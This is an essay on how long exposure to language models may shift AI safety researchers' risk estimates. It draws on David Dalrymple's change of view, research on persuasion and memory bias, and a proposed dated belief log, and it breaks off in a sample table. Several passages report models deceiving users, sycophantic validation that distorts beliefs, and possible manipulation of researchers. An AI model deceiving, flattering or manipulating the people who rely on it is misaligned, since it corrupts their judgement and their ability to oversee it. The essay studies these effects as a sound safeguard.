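# Belief logs and pre-registered forecasts for detecting drift in a researcher's views on AI risk

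## What drift is and why a researcher may not notice it

AI safety researchers often spend much of their working time with the systems they study. One of them might put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 30 per cent in January, talk with a language model every working day, and find in July that 15 per cent seems about right. If a colleague asked which conversation changed the estimate, the researcher might look back through six months of transcripts and be unable to pick one out.

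Nothing in this story shows that anything went wrong. Six months of close work with a model teaches a researcher a lot about it, and some of that may be reassuring. But the researcher also spent hundreds of hours reading helpful, agreeable text, which can change a person's opinions without giving them a reason they would defend. The story has at least one real counterpart in David Dalrymple, a safety researcher who writes as davidad. According to Vals in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, he now thinks it unlikely that language models scaled up to superintelligence would kill everyone. In the dialogue *Is there a natural abstraction of good*, he told Gabriel Alfour that his more hopeful view came partly from talking with such models.

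### Learning and drift

A person's credence in a claim is the probability they give it, such as the 30 per cent of January. Exposure is extended interaction with an AI system or its output that could change a person's views, so it includes reading a model's long reports as well as talking with it. A shift is any difference between a person's earlier and current beliefs, whatever its cause. A shift is learning if the evidence and arguments the person met support it, and drift if they do not and exposure produced it.

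The same fall from 30 to 15 per cent can be learning or drift. Suppose the researcher's worry rested largely on the premise that nobody could find a hidden aim inside a model. Between January and July, three separate teams plant hidden aims in models, and outside inspectors find them every time. The researcher reads the papers, asks a model to explain the statistics, checks the explanation and lowers the credence. This is learning, even though a model helped. Suppose instead that the researcher gets six months of patient help from a model with code and drafts, sees no new result that bears on the premise, and comes to feel that a system like this would hardly hurt anyone. The credence again falls to 15 per cent, but this time through drift.

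Drift can go in either direction, because a model can make a researcher more or less worried about AI risk. A researcher can also drift towards the truth by luck, so a view that has drifted isn't necessarily wrong. An unsupported shift doesn't count as drift if something other than the model caused it, such as a new employer or a bad winter.

Most real shifts will mix learning and drift, and Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much is learning. It multiplies a person's old odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how probable the new evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how probable it would be if the claim were false. A credence of 30 per cent is odds of 3 to 7, and 15 per cent is odds of 3 to 17. Moving from the first to the second requires evidence about 2.4 times as probable if AI turns out safe as if it does not. If the evidence of those six months was only 1.3 times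 as probable if AI turns out safe, the credence should have stopped near 25 per cent. Five points of the fall would then be learning, and the other ten would be drift if exposure caused them. The difficulty is that the researcher must estimate the 1.3 with the same judgement that may have drifted.

### Why views on AI risk are hard to check

A weather forecaster whose judgement slips finds out within days, but most claims about AI catastrophe will not resolve for years or decades. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) 172 questions about threats to humanity. Only 38 have resolved so far, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, and the next batch comes due in 2030. Claims about what AI can do sometimes resolve quickly. For example,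 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance. But accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with what the participants believed about existential risk, so we cannot yet use short-run records to decide whose view of catastrophe to trust.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to find near-term questions that bear more directly on the dispute. In April and May 2023, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks looking for questions, mostly resolving by 2030, whose answers would change their views most. The median worried participant began with a 25 per cent chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and ended at 20 per cent, while the median sceptic went from 0.10 to 0.12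 per cent. One of the best questions they found would close about 5 per cent of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for the median pair. This is an average over the possible answers as participants saw them in 2023, and a surprising answer could close more of the gap. Even so, the researcher in the example cannot count on the next few years to show whether the fall to 15 per cent was right.

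Until outcomes are known, a researcher's view on AI risk rests on judgement. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast and sort their premises by kind. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists disagreed mostly about forecasts and causes, and rarely about current facts. For example, Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, agree about the present state of the technology but disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from failures. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that guests' private reasons may differ from what they say on a podcast. Still, nobody can look up whether a future failure will be recoverable the way they can look up a current fact, so a belief about it can drift some way before any evidence contradicts it.

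A safety researcher's evidence comes partly from conversation with the AI systems being studied, which developers train to give answers that people rate well. We would expect a thoughtful, courteous reply about the dangers of AI from a safe model, but also from a model that had only learned what people like to read, or from one whose training had left a harmful tendency that ordinary conversation does not bring out. When the reply is about equally likely in all three cases, the likelihood ratio is close to one, and the reply should hardly change the researcher's view. Over six months, though, such replies may influence the researcher much more than they should.

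### The routes of influence

Exposure could move a researcher's view of AI risk by at least five routes:

- Argument: the model offers reasons and evidence that the researcher finds convincing.
- Flattery: the model endorses what the researcher already half believes, and the belief hardens.
- Familiarity and liking: months of pleasant, useful contact make harm from such a system difficult to picture.
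- Repeated framing: the model puts the question the same way each time, perhaps as an engineering problem, until other ways of putting it stop coming to mind.
- Adopted vocabulary: the researcher takes over the model's terms, and with them the assumptions built into those terms.

Argument is the most likely of these to involve learning, but people can find a bad argument convincing, so feeling convinced is weak evidence that an argument was good. Experiments on conspiracy beliefs have tested persuasion in both directions. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested whether evidence is what persuades people when AI dialogues weaken these beliefs. People who held such a belief had three rounds of chat with GPT-4, whose instructions varied by group and in one version ruled out facts, and then rated the belief again on a scale of 0 to 100. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe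 conspiracies* (2026) used the same scale before and after a conversation and found that models can also talk people into these beliefs.

The largest body of data on flattery comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, which analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. Roughly 1 in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, most commonly through sycophantic validation, in which the model confirms whatever the user proposes. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more favourably than usual. These figures measure potential rather than confirmed harm, and the rate was close to zero in software development, which makes up a good part of many researchers' use. But in the typical bad case, a user proposed a speculative theory or an unfalsifiable claim and the model agreed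 enthusiastically. Conversations about humanity's future resemble that case more than debugging does.

Framing and vocabulary are easiest to study in writing. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some of them had a writing assistant that the experimenters had set to favour one side. The assistant only suggested sentences and did not debate the question, but it affected the opinions in their posts and shifted the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

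The evidence for familiarity is thinner. Alfour, in the dialogue with Dalrymple, argues that any long interaction changes a person's associations, tastes and imagined audience (the people whose reactions one pictures while thinking), and that neither intelligence nor temperament protects against it. He offers this as his own view of how minds work and cites no experiment. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a month-long study, reports that participants' rate of agreement with the AI rose from 20.9 per cent at the start to 28.5 per cent in the fourth week, with no detectable change in its measure of independent thinking. The rise could reflect growing deference, or a sensible response to a system that had proved reliable on the task, and the agreement rate alone is not enough to tell which.

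### Why the change can pass unnoticed

People under this kind of influence tend to feel in control. In the interviews for *Reactive Writers* (2026), participants who had written with an opinionated assistant were very confident that they controlled the text, and one flatly denied any influence, even though the assistant had steered which ideas they took up. Because they could reject any sentence it suggested, they had little reason to ask what else they might have written.

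A warning does not seem to prevent this. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 669 writers chose between their own paragraph and an AI version of it, and some first had to acknowledge a notice that AI can distort what a writer means. Without a notice, 57.8 per cent strictly preferred the AI version. The notices made no reliable difference to that preference or to how often people edited the AI text. A safety researcher knows more about these risks than an ordinary volunteer and may do better, but this result gives no reason to assume that knowing about distortion is enough to prevent it.

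*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that persuasion spread over many sessions is harder to detect than persuasion within one, and that research on manipulative chatbots has concentrated on single sessions. Two recent experiments show this gap. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) measured the beliefs of 1,035 people straight after a manipulative dialogue and did not test whether the changes lasted even for hours. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) lists as an open question whether repeated exposure to consistent answers moves people gradually. If it does, a fall of fifteen points over 120 working days would average an eighth of a point a day, which is too small to feel.

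The reasons behind a belief can also change without the researcher noticing. In the podcast corpus of Koçak and colleagues, 76 per cent of conclusions relied on at least one premise that the speaker never stated, and about a third of causal premises were unstated. A researcher who has never stated the assumption that failures will be unrecoverable has no earlier statement to compare against when that assumption weakens. In the 2023 collaboration, where worried and sceptical participants met to exchange arguments, many did not attribute their updates to arguments made during the project.

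### The methods and the views that oppose them

If memory and introspection are unreliable here, a researcher can use external checks. One is a belief log, a dated record of credences and the reasons for them that the researcher does not alter afterwards. In the example, the researcher could at least use it to confirm that the January figure was 30 and see the reasons for it. Another is a registered forecast, a prediction that the researcher writes down and fixes before a long session with a model or before some event, so that the outcome can prove it wrong. A third is a comparison group of colleagues who started with similar views and information but lacked the exposure to the model. If their credences fell by just as much over the same months, the model is a less likely cause.

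Some critics of these methods argue that the change is learning. People who have spent a thousand hours with a system know things about it that others do not, and treating their new opinion as a symptom discards that knowledge. Other critics argue that detection comes too late, because the researcher's judgement has already shifted by the time they read the log, and that it is safer to limit exposure in the first place. Alfour recommends against counting hours of conversation with models as evidence at all. Dalrymple, though his own view has changed, still thinks it best that some people refuse to engage with language models, as a hedge. Much of the disagreement is about how large the shifts are and whether researchers can use a written record to tell drift from learning.

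Searches of the web and preprint archives found no published trial of any of the three methods on AI researchers. The closest study is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which recorded people's views before and after a single event at Harvard University. The influence there was a live discussion, not months spent with a model. Among attendees with little prior familiarity, 60 per cent raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Confidence rose across the whole sample, including among people whose estimates did not change, so a log that recorded only estimates would have missed part of the event's effect.

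## One researcher's change of view, and the argument that it was learning

David Dalrymple has publicly described how he went from no worry about AI risk to a great deal of it, and then most of the way back. Part of the last change came from conversations with language models, and he argues that these taught him something true about the models. If he is right, a researcher who treats every such change as an error will discard good evidence.

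### From unworried to worried and most of the way back

In April 2012 Dalrymple was 20, a doctoral student at Harvard who planned to simulate the nervous system of a worm. When a reader asked about the dangers of advanced technology, he replied "I'm just not worried about AI risk" (davidad 2012, *Why I Moved from AI to Neuroscience*). He didn't believe a superintelligence would keep an arbitrary goal that someone gave it, such as making as many paperclips as possible. He thought a mind that clever would put the compulsion aside or remove it. He added that he valued technological progress very highly and was probably biased as a result.

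By his own account, davidad changed his mind when the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He told Vals in January 2026 that the match made him realise that dangerous strategic ability could develop without wisdom, or any values beyond a narrow goal. His posts on the forum LessWrong have a gap from April 2012 to December 2021, so we depend mostly on his later recollection for the date of this change. His later worry is easier to document. In December 2022 he posted a threat model for existential safety and a plan for building powerful AI safely, and in July 2023 he proposed limits on computing power to reduce the risk of an accident during training. He put the chance of doom at seventy-something percent in 2022, according to *Alignment with Awakening*, a mid-2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

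Dalrymple casually tried out each new model. In an interview for the Center for Humane Technology's *Have We Trained AI to Lie to Itself*, he recalls some "very unsettling interactions" with chatbots in late 2024. He says that in the last three months of that year he posted many tweets discouraging people from drawing any conclusions from long conversations with models.

Just over a year later, in two public dialogues, one with Alfour and one with Vals, he said he now thought AI development would probably lead somewhere acceptable by default. He put the remaining risk at 5 to 8 per cent, which he still called unacceptable. By mid-2026 his estimate had fallen below 5 per cent, according to The Cognitive Revolution. This figure and the one for 2022 come from an introduction to the episode that Anthropic's model Fable 5 wrote at the host's request. The introduction includes a conflict-of-interest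 warning because Dalrymple thinks well of Fable 5.

A fall from 70 to 5 per cent takes the odds of doom from 7 to 3 down to 1 to 19. To justify that, the evidence would have to be about 44 times as likely if AI turns out well as if it doesn't. Part of the fall could come from a change in what he counts as doom. He told Vals that keeping recognisably human systems in control of the far future is an "anti-goal" for him. Someone who thinks losing such control would be a catastrophe could accept all his predictions and still give a much higher number.

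### The case for learning

Dalrymple says that conversations with models restored his confidence that there is a natural abstraction of good, but he doesn't say they produced the whole fall. A natural abstraction is roughly a concept that very different minds would all discover, and he learned the phrase from the researcher John Wentworth. Dalrymple believes that goodness is such a concept, and that language models went from imitating human values to grasping it somewhere between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

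He agrees with Alfour that even in 2026 the models often try to deceive their users, but he compares them to a calculus student who has understood differentiation and still makes mistakes in an exam. Such a student's mistakes differ from those of one who has only memorised the rules, and are more likely to go away with practice. If models have understood goodness in this sense, he thinks that letting them reflect on themselves and improve their successors will tend to bring them closer to it.

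Before 2012, he thought that a mind superhuman in every domain would also be superhuman at morality. From 2016 to 2023, he thought that a mind could have strategic ability without moral ability, as AlphaZero did. AlphaZero was a successor of AlphaGo that learned its games from scratch. He told Alfour that what he has seen in recent models is vastly more likely on the older view. He now thinks that a mind can have strategic ability without moral ability, but that in practice the most efficient way to acquire strategic ability is to learn almost all human concepts, including moral ones, and make them more coherent. His claim about recent models is about a likelihood ratio, and if his observations are sound, the resulting shift in his view is learning.

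Most of those observations come from conversation. Dalrymple says that people with more than 1,000 hours of experience, including himself and a researcher known as janus, can get a good sense of a new model in about two hours. He thinks question-and-answer benchmarks entirely miss what they are looking for. A misalignment score that Anthropic publishes is correlated with it, though not reliably. Tests in realistic settings, such as having a model run a vending machine, produce interesting information that he finds hard to interpret without talking to the model directly. If this is right, a safety researcher who avoids long conversations with models keeps their judgement free of the models' influence, but has not directly observed what they are judging.

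His ratings of particular models give this argument some support. According to The Cognitive Revolution, he has asked whether each new model since GPT-2 was becoming wise. For years he answered no, then he answered yes for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4. He called OpenAI's o3 "a pathological liar", and he considered Opus 4.7 and 4.8 steps in the wrong direction before he approved of Fable 5. If spending hours with models simply made him fonder of them, we would expect his ratings to rise steadily, but they have also fallen.

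The researcher's change of view could still reflect a subtler bias. Models have become much better at producing text that sounds wise, so someone responding to the style of the answers might also have switched from no to yes when the newer models arrived. The podcast introduction contains a similar observation about Fable 5, which agreed with one of Dalrymple's views about how a good AI should behave. We would expect that agreement equally whether the model had grasped something real about goodness or only reflected what wise-sounding people approve of.

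Dalrymple also has evidence that others can examine. He told Vals that misalignment scores reached a turning point around mid-2024, when developers began using models to produce better training data for later models. He thinks Opus 4.5 is much closer to robustly good than o3, whose training relied heavily on rewards for answers that a program can check. In his view, Opus 4.5's training relied more on feedback from AI. He also cites research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in many others. He infers that good behaviour can spread the same way.

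This evidence is suggestive but seems too weak to support a factor of 44. The two models come from different companies and differ in many ways besides the source of their rewards. He himself describes the misalignment score as an unreliable guide to what he cares about. A model that generalises badness broadly, as in emergent misalignment, might also generalise goodness broadly, but the dispute is about whether its developers have taught it goodness or only pleasant manners. He and Vals left a full discussion of the evidence for a later dialogue.

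Their list of topics for that dialogue includes evidence from direct investigation that Dalrymple calls non-transferable. On the podcast he said he "can't even transfer" his evidence, and he warned listeners not to update on the strength of his conviction. This position is unusual for someone whose estimate has moved so far, but it is consistent, because a person can learn from experience that they cannot share. Other people would then have to decide how far to trust that person while trying to find out whether his judgement is still reliable.

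### How he tests his explanations

Dalrymple describes his method as close to the philosopher Peter Lipton's inference to the best explanation. He keeps several explanations of what he has seen in mind, looks for simpler ones, and asks other people for any he may have missed. When he talks with a model, he tries to doubt both that its statements are true and that they reflect anything the model robustly believes.

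To choose between explanations, he compares how different checkpoints of a model (versions saved at different points in training) respond to the same context, and how one checkpoint responds under different system prompts (the instructions that come before a conversation). Suppose a model gives thoughtful advice against deceiving a friend. If the advice disappears when the system prompt no longer mentions honesty, the prompt probably produced it. If the advice persists across a dozen different prompts, and a later checkpoint gives it where an earlier one did not, training is a better explanation.

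This procedure is sensible and should catch some mistakes that a person would make after a single impressive conversation. But it tests explanations of the model, and Dalrymple still judges every answer. If months of contact have changed what strikes him as wise, he will apply the changed standard to every checkpoint. He told Alfour that he had intentionally amplified the models' effect on him to get more information from the conversations, and that he would have stayed away from them if his goal had been his own epistemic integrity. He talked to them anyway because he thinks understanding these systems matters more to how the arrival of superintelligence goes.

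The comparisons would be more convincing if we knew which results would make Dalrymple worried again. Vals proposed discussing this, but neither dialogue contains a specific answer. Dalrymple told Alfour that he adjusts pretty rapidly when his beliefs conflict with what he observes. Alfour replied that he has met many communists and libertarians who say in complete good faith that they would change their minds given evidence. He argued that sharp evidence seldom arrives, so people can keep making small repairs to the theory they hold, and no rival theory ever looks better.

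Dalrymple comes closest to an answer by making predictions. He expects the change he perceives in the models' moral understanding to become measurable. He says this happened with his earlier prediction about a jump in AI capabilities in 2024, which also rested on "vibes" at first. He thinks that within a few years people will broadly recognise some language models as safe and effective mental health interventions, and he predicts that much of the confusion about classic moral dilemmas will be gone by 2032.

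If these predictions fail, that should count against him, but most are hard to use as tests. He already favours letting AI systems improve themselves faster, and 2032 is a long time to wait for evidence on that decision. Even if people did agree about abortion or euthanasia in 2032, the result would be ambiguous, since they might agree because they had consulted similar models that influenced them in the same direction.

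In 2012 a reader asked davidad whether anything could make him worried, and he answered "Naturally". He thought learning more about intelligence might do it, and he named the existence of brilliant but deranged people as the strongest argument for AI risk. Four years later a Go program changed his mind. He had been sincerely open to persuasion but had not foreseen what would persuade him, so his lack of a good answer in 2026 is only weak evidence that his mind is closed. Still, it leaves outsiders with no agreed point at which to say that his new view has failed.

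### Alfour's expectation

Dalrymple said that talking to models had restored his confidence in a natural abstraction of good, and Alfour replied that he and some others he would not name had expected this. He linked it to his earlier point that the answers people draw from a model are closely related to their own psychology. At the least, the answers share the users' vocabulary and way of understanding, because people who get nothing intelligible from models stop using them. Dalrymple said this was worth discussing, since it would decide whether many readers paid him any attention. But Alfour didn't want to analyse him in public, and they turned to how people in general should weigh hours of conversation with a model.

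If Alfour's expectation was well founded, it would greatly weaken Dalrymple's testimony. Suppose that Alfour, knowing Dalrymple well, had given an 80 per cent chance that he would come away reassured, whether or not the models were good. An outsider could then learn nothing about the models from Dalrymple's reassurance. Suppose instead that the chance was 80 per cent if the models were good and 40 per cent if they were not. His reassurance would then double the odds that they were good, raising an outsider's initial estimate of 50 per cent to about 67 per cent.

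Alfour did not give a probability or point to a dated prediction. We also don't know whether he expected the same change in other researchers who talked with models for as long and did not change. People tend to remember their expectations as clearer than they were, so a remark made after the event is much weaker evidence than a note written in 2024 would be.

Dalrymple had also held a similar view before, which made the change less surprising. In 2012 he proposed "sophistication or integrated information" as a way to measure progress, and he was content for a superior civilisation to replace humanity eventually. In January 2026 he told Vals that goodness has to do with exploring diverse futures and integrating their information. He had published the core of this idea about a decade before anyone could use ChatGPT, so the models cannot have given it to him. They might have revived it by agreeing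 with something he still half believed, or they might have given him good evidence that he had been right at 20. Dalrymple takes the second view, and says he is tempted to reinstate the old comments, which he had formally retracted.

### Vendrov's dilemma and the replies to it

Ivan Vendrov, who also writes about AI, responded to the dialogues by presenting two possibilities. If Dalrymple is wrong, models have convinced one of the people who best understood the danger that models are safe enough to improve themselves. In that case, Vendrov argued, the field should keep some researchers away from models, a precaution Dalrymple also supports. If Dalrymple is right, the technical problem of alignment is basically solved, and the remaining task is to scale up the good models quickly and hold back the bad ones. Vendrov later cautioned that his summary did not fairly represent Dalrymple's view.

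The case drew attention because either possibility in the dilemma would be important news. But Dalrymple doesn't claim that the alignment problem is solved. He distinguishes between a model that has learned what goodness is, one that acts on it by default, and one that acts on it even when someone is trying to corrupt it. He still works on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system does what its designers specified. He also calls a risk of 5 to 8 per cent unacceptable, which he would have little reason to do if he thought alignment research was no longer needed.

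Several people who answered Vendrov thought both of his possibilities were too extreme. One replied that conversation with a model is some evidence that its successors will be aligned, but that Dalrymple has become more confident than the evidence warrants. He has been overconfident before. In comments early in the worm project, he gave a 76 per cent chance that a complete functional simulation of the worm's nervous system would exist by June 2014, a 99.8 per cent chance that it would exist by January 2020, and only a 0.16 per cent chance that the problem would prove too hard to finish by then. An October 2021 review of the field was titled *No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years*.

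He had accepted at the time that his estimate was probably an instance of the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take, and remarked that knowing about the fallacy did not make it go away. One failed forecast he made at 20 about his own project is a poor guide to his judgement of AI fourteen years later, but it does show extreme confidence that no language model caused. If ordinary overconfidence of this kind explains why his risk estimate fell too far, the excess isn't drift, because exposure did not produce it.

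Another reply was that people come to love what they spend their time on. Its author first made this argument about a different researcher with long exposure. Economists tend to play down the horrors of capitalism, and military history enthusiasts tend to play down those of war, although both usually know far more about their subject than other people do. Affection for Claude could develop in the same way without any model having deceived anyone, and a change of view caused by that affection would be drift. Dalrymple's harsh ratings of some models count against a simple version of this explanation. They fit better with a version in which he became attached to particular models or to a particular manner.

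Another objection is that even if Dalrymple is largely right about current models, their good behaviour may not last. It may depend on continuing work by alignment researchers, or on features of today's training methods that developers will abandon. An experienced person can learn a good deal about Opus 4.5 by talking to it for two hours, but this is only indirect evidence about far more capable successors, which account for most of the risk that Dalrymple is estimating. If this objection is correct, he learned something real about the models he spoke to but drew a mistaken prediction from it.

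### When he changed, and why

We can be confident that Dalrymple's view changed, and we can date the last change fairly well. His posts show that he was worried in 2022 and 2023. He says that in late 2024 he was still warning people about long conversations with models. In January 2026 he said that his confidence in a natural abstraction of good had returned over the previous year. He added that his 2024 self would find this suspicious, as would anyone who fears that a powerful prediction system might contain something that manipulates the people who rely on it.

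Most of the change therefore seems to fall in 2025, when several possible causes coincided. He was talking a great deal with models, the models were improving quickly, and the political outlook had changed. In 2023 he spoke in favour of international governance at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley, but by January 2026 he saw little hope in it, because governments had lost interest and he thought the spread of powerful AI could no longer be prevented. He gives this as a reason for now favouring faster progress. It might also have affected his estimate of the risk, since people have a motive to believe that the only option they have left is safe.

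Monthly estimates with reasons attached would have helped to separate these causes. If his estimate had dropped in the week that new misalignment scores came out, the scores would be a plausible reason. If it had dropped by a point or two after each long evening with Opus 4, in months without any relevant results, we would suspect the conversations and could ask what he had observed in them. He repeatedly asked whether each new model was becoming wise, which is close to such a record, but we know the answers mainly from what he said in 2026.

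The best public evidence for what caused the change is his own statement that talking with models restored a belief he had once held. He doesn't say how much of the fall in his risk estimate came from that belief. His statement is good evidence that exposure to models played a part, but exposure would have played a part whether he learned from them or drifted.

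## Keeping a dated record of beliefs and reasons

A belief log would have supplied the monthly estimates and reasons missing from Dalrymple's case. The main argument for keeping a log is that memory is an unreliable substitute. People who have changed their minds tend to remember their old view as closer to their new one than it was, so a researcher who relies on memory to check for drift will tend to underestimate it.

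### How people remember a view they have changed

Bem and McConnell reported an early version of this finding in 1970. They had people write essays against their own opinions, which tends to move the writer towards the essay's position, and then asked them what they had thought beforehand. According to Wood (1982), in *The retrieval of attitude relevant information from memory*, people recalled their earlier attitudes as similar to their current ones, even though their attitudes had just changed. The finding supported self-perception theory, which holds that people often infer their attitudes from what they have recently done, much as an observer would.

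Goethals and Reckman (1973) changed opinions through conversation, which is closer to the researcher's situation. They asked high school students about several social issues, including busing children to racially integrate schools. A couple of weeks later (according to PsyBlog's *Our Secret Attitude Changes*), students who agreed with one another about busing met in small groups, and in each group a person working for the experimenters argued strongly for the opposite view. The students moved towards that person's position. When they tried to recall their original answers, they remembered them as closer to their new opinions than to their old ones.

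*Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe and Williams, 2018) gives the clearest numbers. At the start of a semester, psychology students rated their belief that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child, on a scale from 1 to 9. The experimenters invited back only those with a definite view, 128 in the first experiment and 117 in the second. Six to eleven weeks later, these students read a one-sided text of about 1,900 words on the research, either for or against their view. They rated their belief again and then tried to recall their original rating. In the averages below, 1 is the strongest form of the view a student started with, and higher numbers are more moderate.

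| Text | Original rating | Rating after reading | Original rating as recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, opposing | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Experiment 1, supporting | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Experiment 2, opposing | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| Experiment 2, supporting | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

In the first experiment, an opposing text moved students' views by 1.79 points, but their new views were only 0.44 points from the old views they remembered. They failed to recall about three-quarters of the change, and the fraction was the same in the second experiment. Some of this is probably ordinary forgetting. All these students started near an end of the scale, so their errors had more room to fall towards the middle, and even those who read a supporting text recalled their old views as 0.42 points more moderate than they were. If we subtract those 0.42 points from the error of the students who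 read the opposing text, they still failed to recall about half of their shift.

Students who understood the text better, as measured by recognising its sentences or listing its evidence, did not seem to recall their earlier beliefs more accurately. Asking people whether their views have changed isn't a good substitute for a record either, because they can miss a real change or report one that did not happen. Wolfe and Williams point to studies in which people read arguments on both sides of a dispute and then reported that their attitudes had become more extreme, though ratings taken before and after tended not to show this.

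Forecasts have a similar problem. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974; journal article 1975) studied predictions about President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Students at two Israeli universities gave a probability for each of fifteen possible outcomes of a trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. After the trip, the experimenters asked the students, without warning, to reproduce their probabilities and then to mark which events they believed had happened.

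For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. The proportion was 67 per cent when the memory test came two weeks after the forecast and 84 per cent when it came several months after. Fischhoff and Beyth fitted a line to these answers, which implies that a student who had given such an event a 40 per cent chance would typically remember giving it about 69 per cent. The bias was much weaker for events that had not happened, where 57 per cent of students mostly remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, a result that could easily be chance.

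Other students made no forecast and said only afterwards what they would have predicted. Their answers showed much the same bias, so there is little sign that stating a forecast protects a person's memory of it. People need a written record of the number they gave. Without one, a researcher who thought in 2024 that an AI system had a 5 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the next year's Mathematical Olympiad might now remember having said 30, and conclude that their picture of AI progress had held up fairly well.

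*Hindsight bias*, an essay that recommends writing predictions down in advance, quotes Fischhoff's explanation that the bias does harm because people who underestimate how much the past surprised them test their theories too weakly and find little reason to change them. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence retells the Nixon experiment as a warning to intelligence analysts. It comments that analysts seldom look, or let themselves look, very surprised by events they are following.

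### Limits of the memory evidence

Most participants in these experiments were students, who may have thought little about the questions before. Wolfe and Williams suggest that some of their participants may have formed a belief only when they answered the questionnaire, which would leave them with little to remember. According to Wood, how much present cues influence an attitude probably depends on how easily the person can recall the original attitude and the information behind it. Safety researchers think about AI risk for a living, and one who has defended a figure of 30 per cent in a dozen talks may well remember it.

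A change as large as Dalrymple's is also hard to forget, particularly with old posts as a reminder. A log would therefore probably help an expert most with small changes and with reasons, because people repeat their headline number to others much more often than the reasoning behind it.

The older experiments also have weaknesses. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, 39 laboratories ran the kind of essay experiment that Bem and McConnell used. Giving people more choice about writing the essay did not significantly change their attitudes, contrary to a well-known finding that both sides of the self-perception debate had tried to explain. This does not contradict the memory result, but it is a reason to put less weight on the theory around it. A brief search found no attempts to replicate the busing experiment directly.

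Memory can also preserve the direction of a change. *Productivity and stress recollection inaccuracy* compared the ratings people gave while working from home with the ratings they later remembered giving. The remembered levels were wrong, but people remembered fairly reliably whether the levels had gone up or down. A researcher might similarly be right that their worry fell over the spring but misremember how worried they were at the start.

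Memory errors do not always make old views seem closer to present ones. *Self-serving biases shape the relationship between future thinking and remembering of elections* asked American voters about their own earlier predictions a week after the presidential election. Harris voters remembered being more optimistic about her chances than they had been, and Trump voters remembered being more pessimistic about his. In both cases the memory was distorted away from the actual result. Researchers therefore need a written record of their old view, because they cannot correct their memory by assuming that the view was further from their present one than it feels and adjusting by a standard amount.

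### What to write in an entry

No one has tested a particular format on AI researchers, so the one below is a proposal. It has six parts.

1. The claim, in wording that never changes. "AI will go badly" is too vague to compare across months. A better version might be: "Before 2100, AI systems acting against their operators' intentions will kill at least a billion people or permanently end human control of government." The researcher copies this into every entry. They may still come to read the same words differently, but at least the words will be the same.

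2. A credence and a range. The range runs from the lowest to the highest figure that the researcher would defend to a colleague that day. It gives some indication of confidence, which can rise while the central estimate stays still, as happened to some people at the Harvard event.

3. The two or three reasons that carry the number. Each should be a full sentence that could turn out false, such as "nobody can reliably find a hidden aim inside a model", because a heading like "interpretability" could later stand for almost anything. The most useful reasons to record are often those that seem too obvious to mention, like the unstated premises in the podcast study by Koçak and colleagues.

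4. What would change the number, and to what. The researcher names a few events that could plausibly happen within a year or so and writes down where each should leave the credence. These are events in the world, and predictions about a coming session with a model are a separate exercise.

5. The hours and kind of exposure since the last entry. Coding, drafting and conversation about AI risk should have separate figures, since they may influence the researcher by different routes. A line on secondary exposure is useful too, such as a colleague's memo that a model mostly wrote. So is a line on anything else that might matter, such as a new job or a bad month.

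6. A timestamp that the researcher cannot alter.

The simplest way to prove an entry's date is to email the entry to a colleague, who keeps it unread. A researcher who wants to keep the text private can instead send only a cryptographic hash of the file, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone edits even one letter. Anyone with both the file and the string can then confirm that they match. The entry should include a line of random characters, because someone could otherwise guess a very short entry by hashing every likely version of it. A file's "last modified" date is weak proof, since its owner can change it.

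On the day of an entry, the researcher starts from a form that contains only the claim and fills in the rest without looking at earlier entries. Greenwald (1975) compares what two theories predict when people who have just acted against an attitude are reminded of it before giving a new rating. Dissonance theory predicts that the reminder will make them change more, because it makes the conflict more noticeable, while self-perception theory predicts that they will change less, because they have less need to infer their attitude from their behaviour. Under both theories, the reminder affects the new answer. A researcher who has just read "30" may also simply write something near 30.

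Before opening the old entry, the researcher can also write down what they think it contains, a method borrowed from Wolfe and Williams that takes about a minute. By comparing this with the actual entry, they can learn how reliable their own memory is on this topic, which no experiment on students can show. They then timestamp the new entry, open the old one, and write any comparison as a separate dated note, leaving both entries unchanged.

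### An entry in January and its follow-up in April

Suppose the researcher from the first section, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30 per cent in January, had kept such a log. The table shows two invented entries, one from January and the next from April.

| | January | April |
|---|---|---|
| Credence (range) | 30% (20–40) | 26% (20–32) |
| First reason | Developers under competitive pressure will release models before they finish testing them. | Developers under competitive pressure will release models before they finish testing them. One did so in March. |
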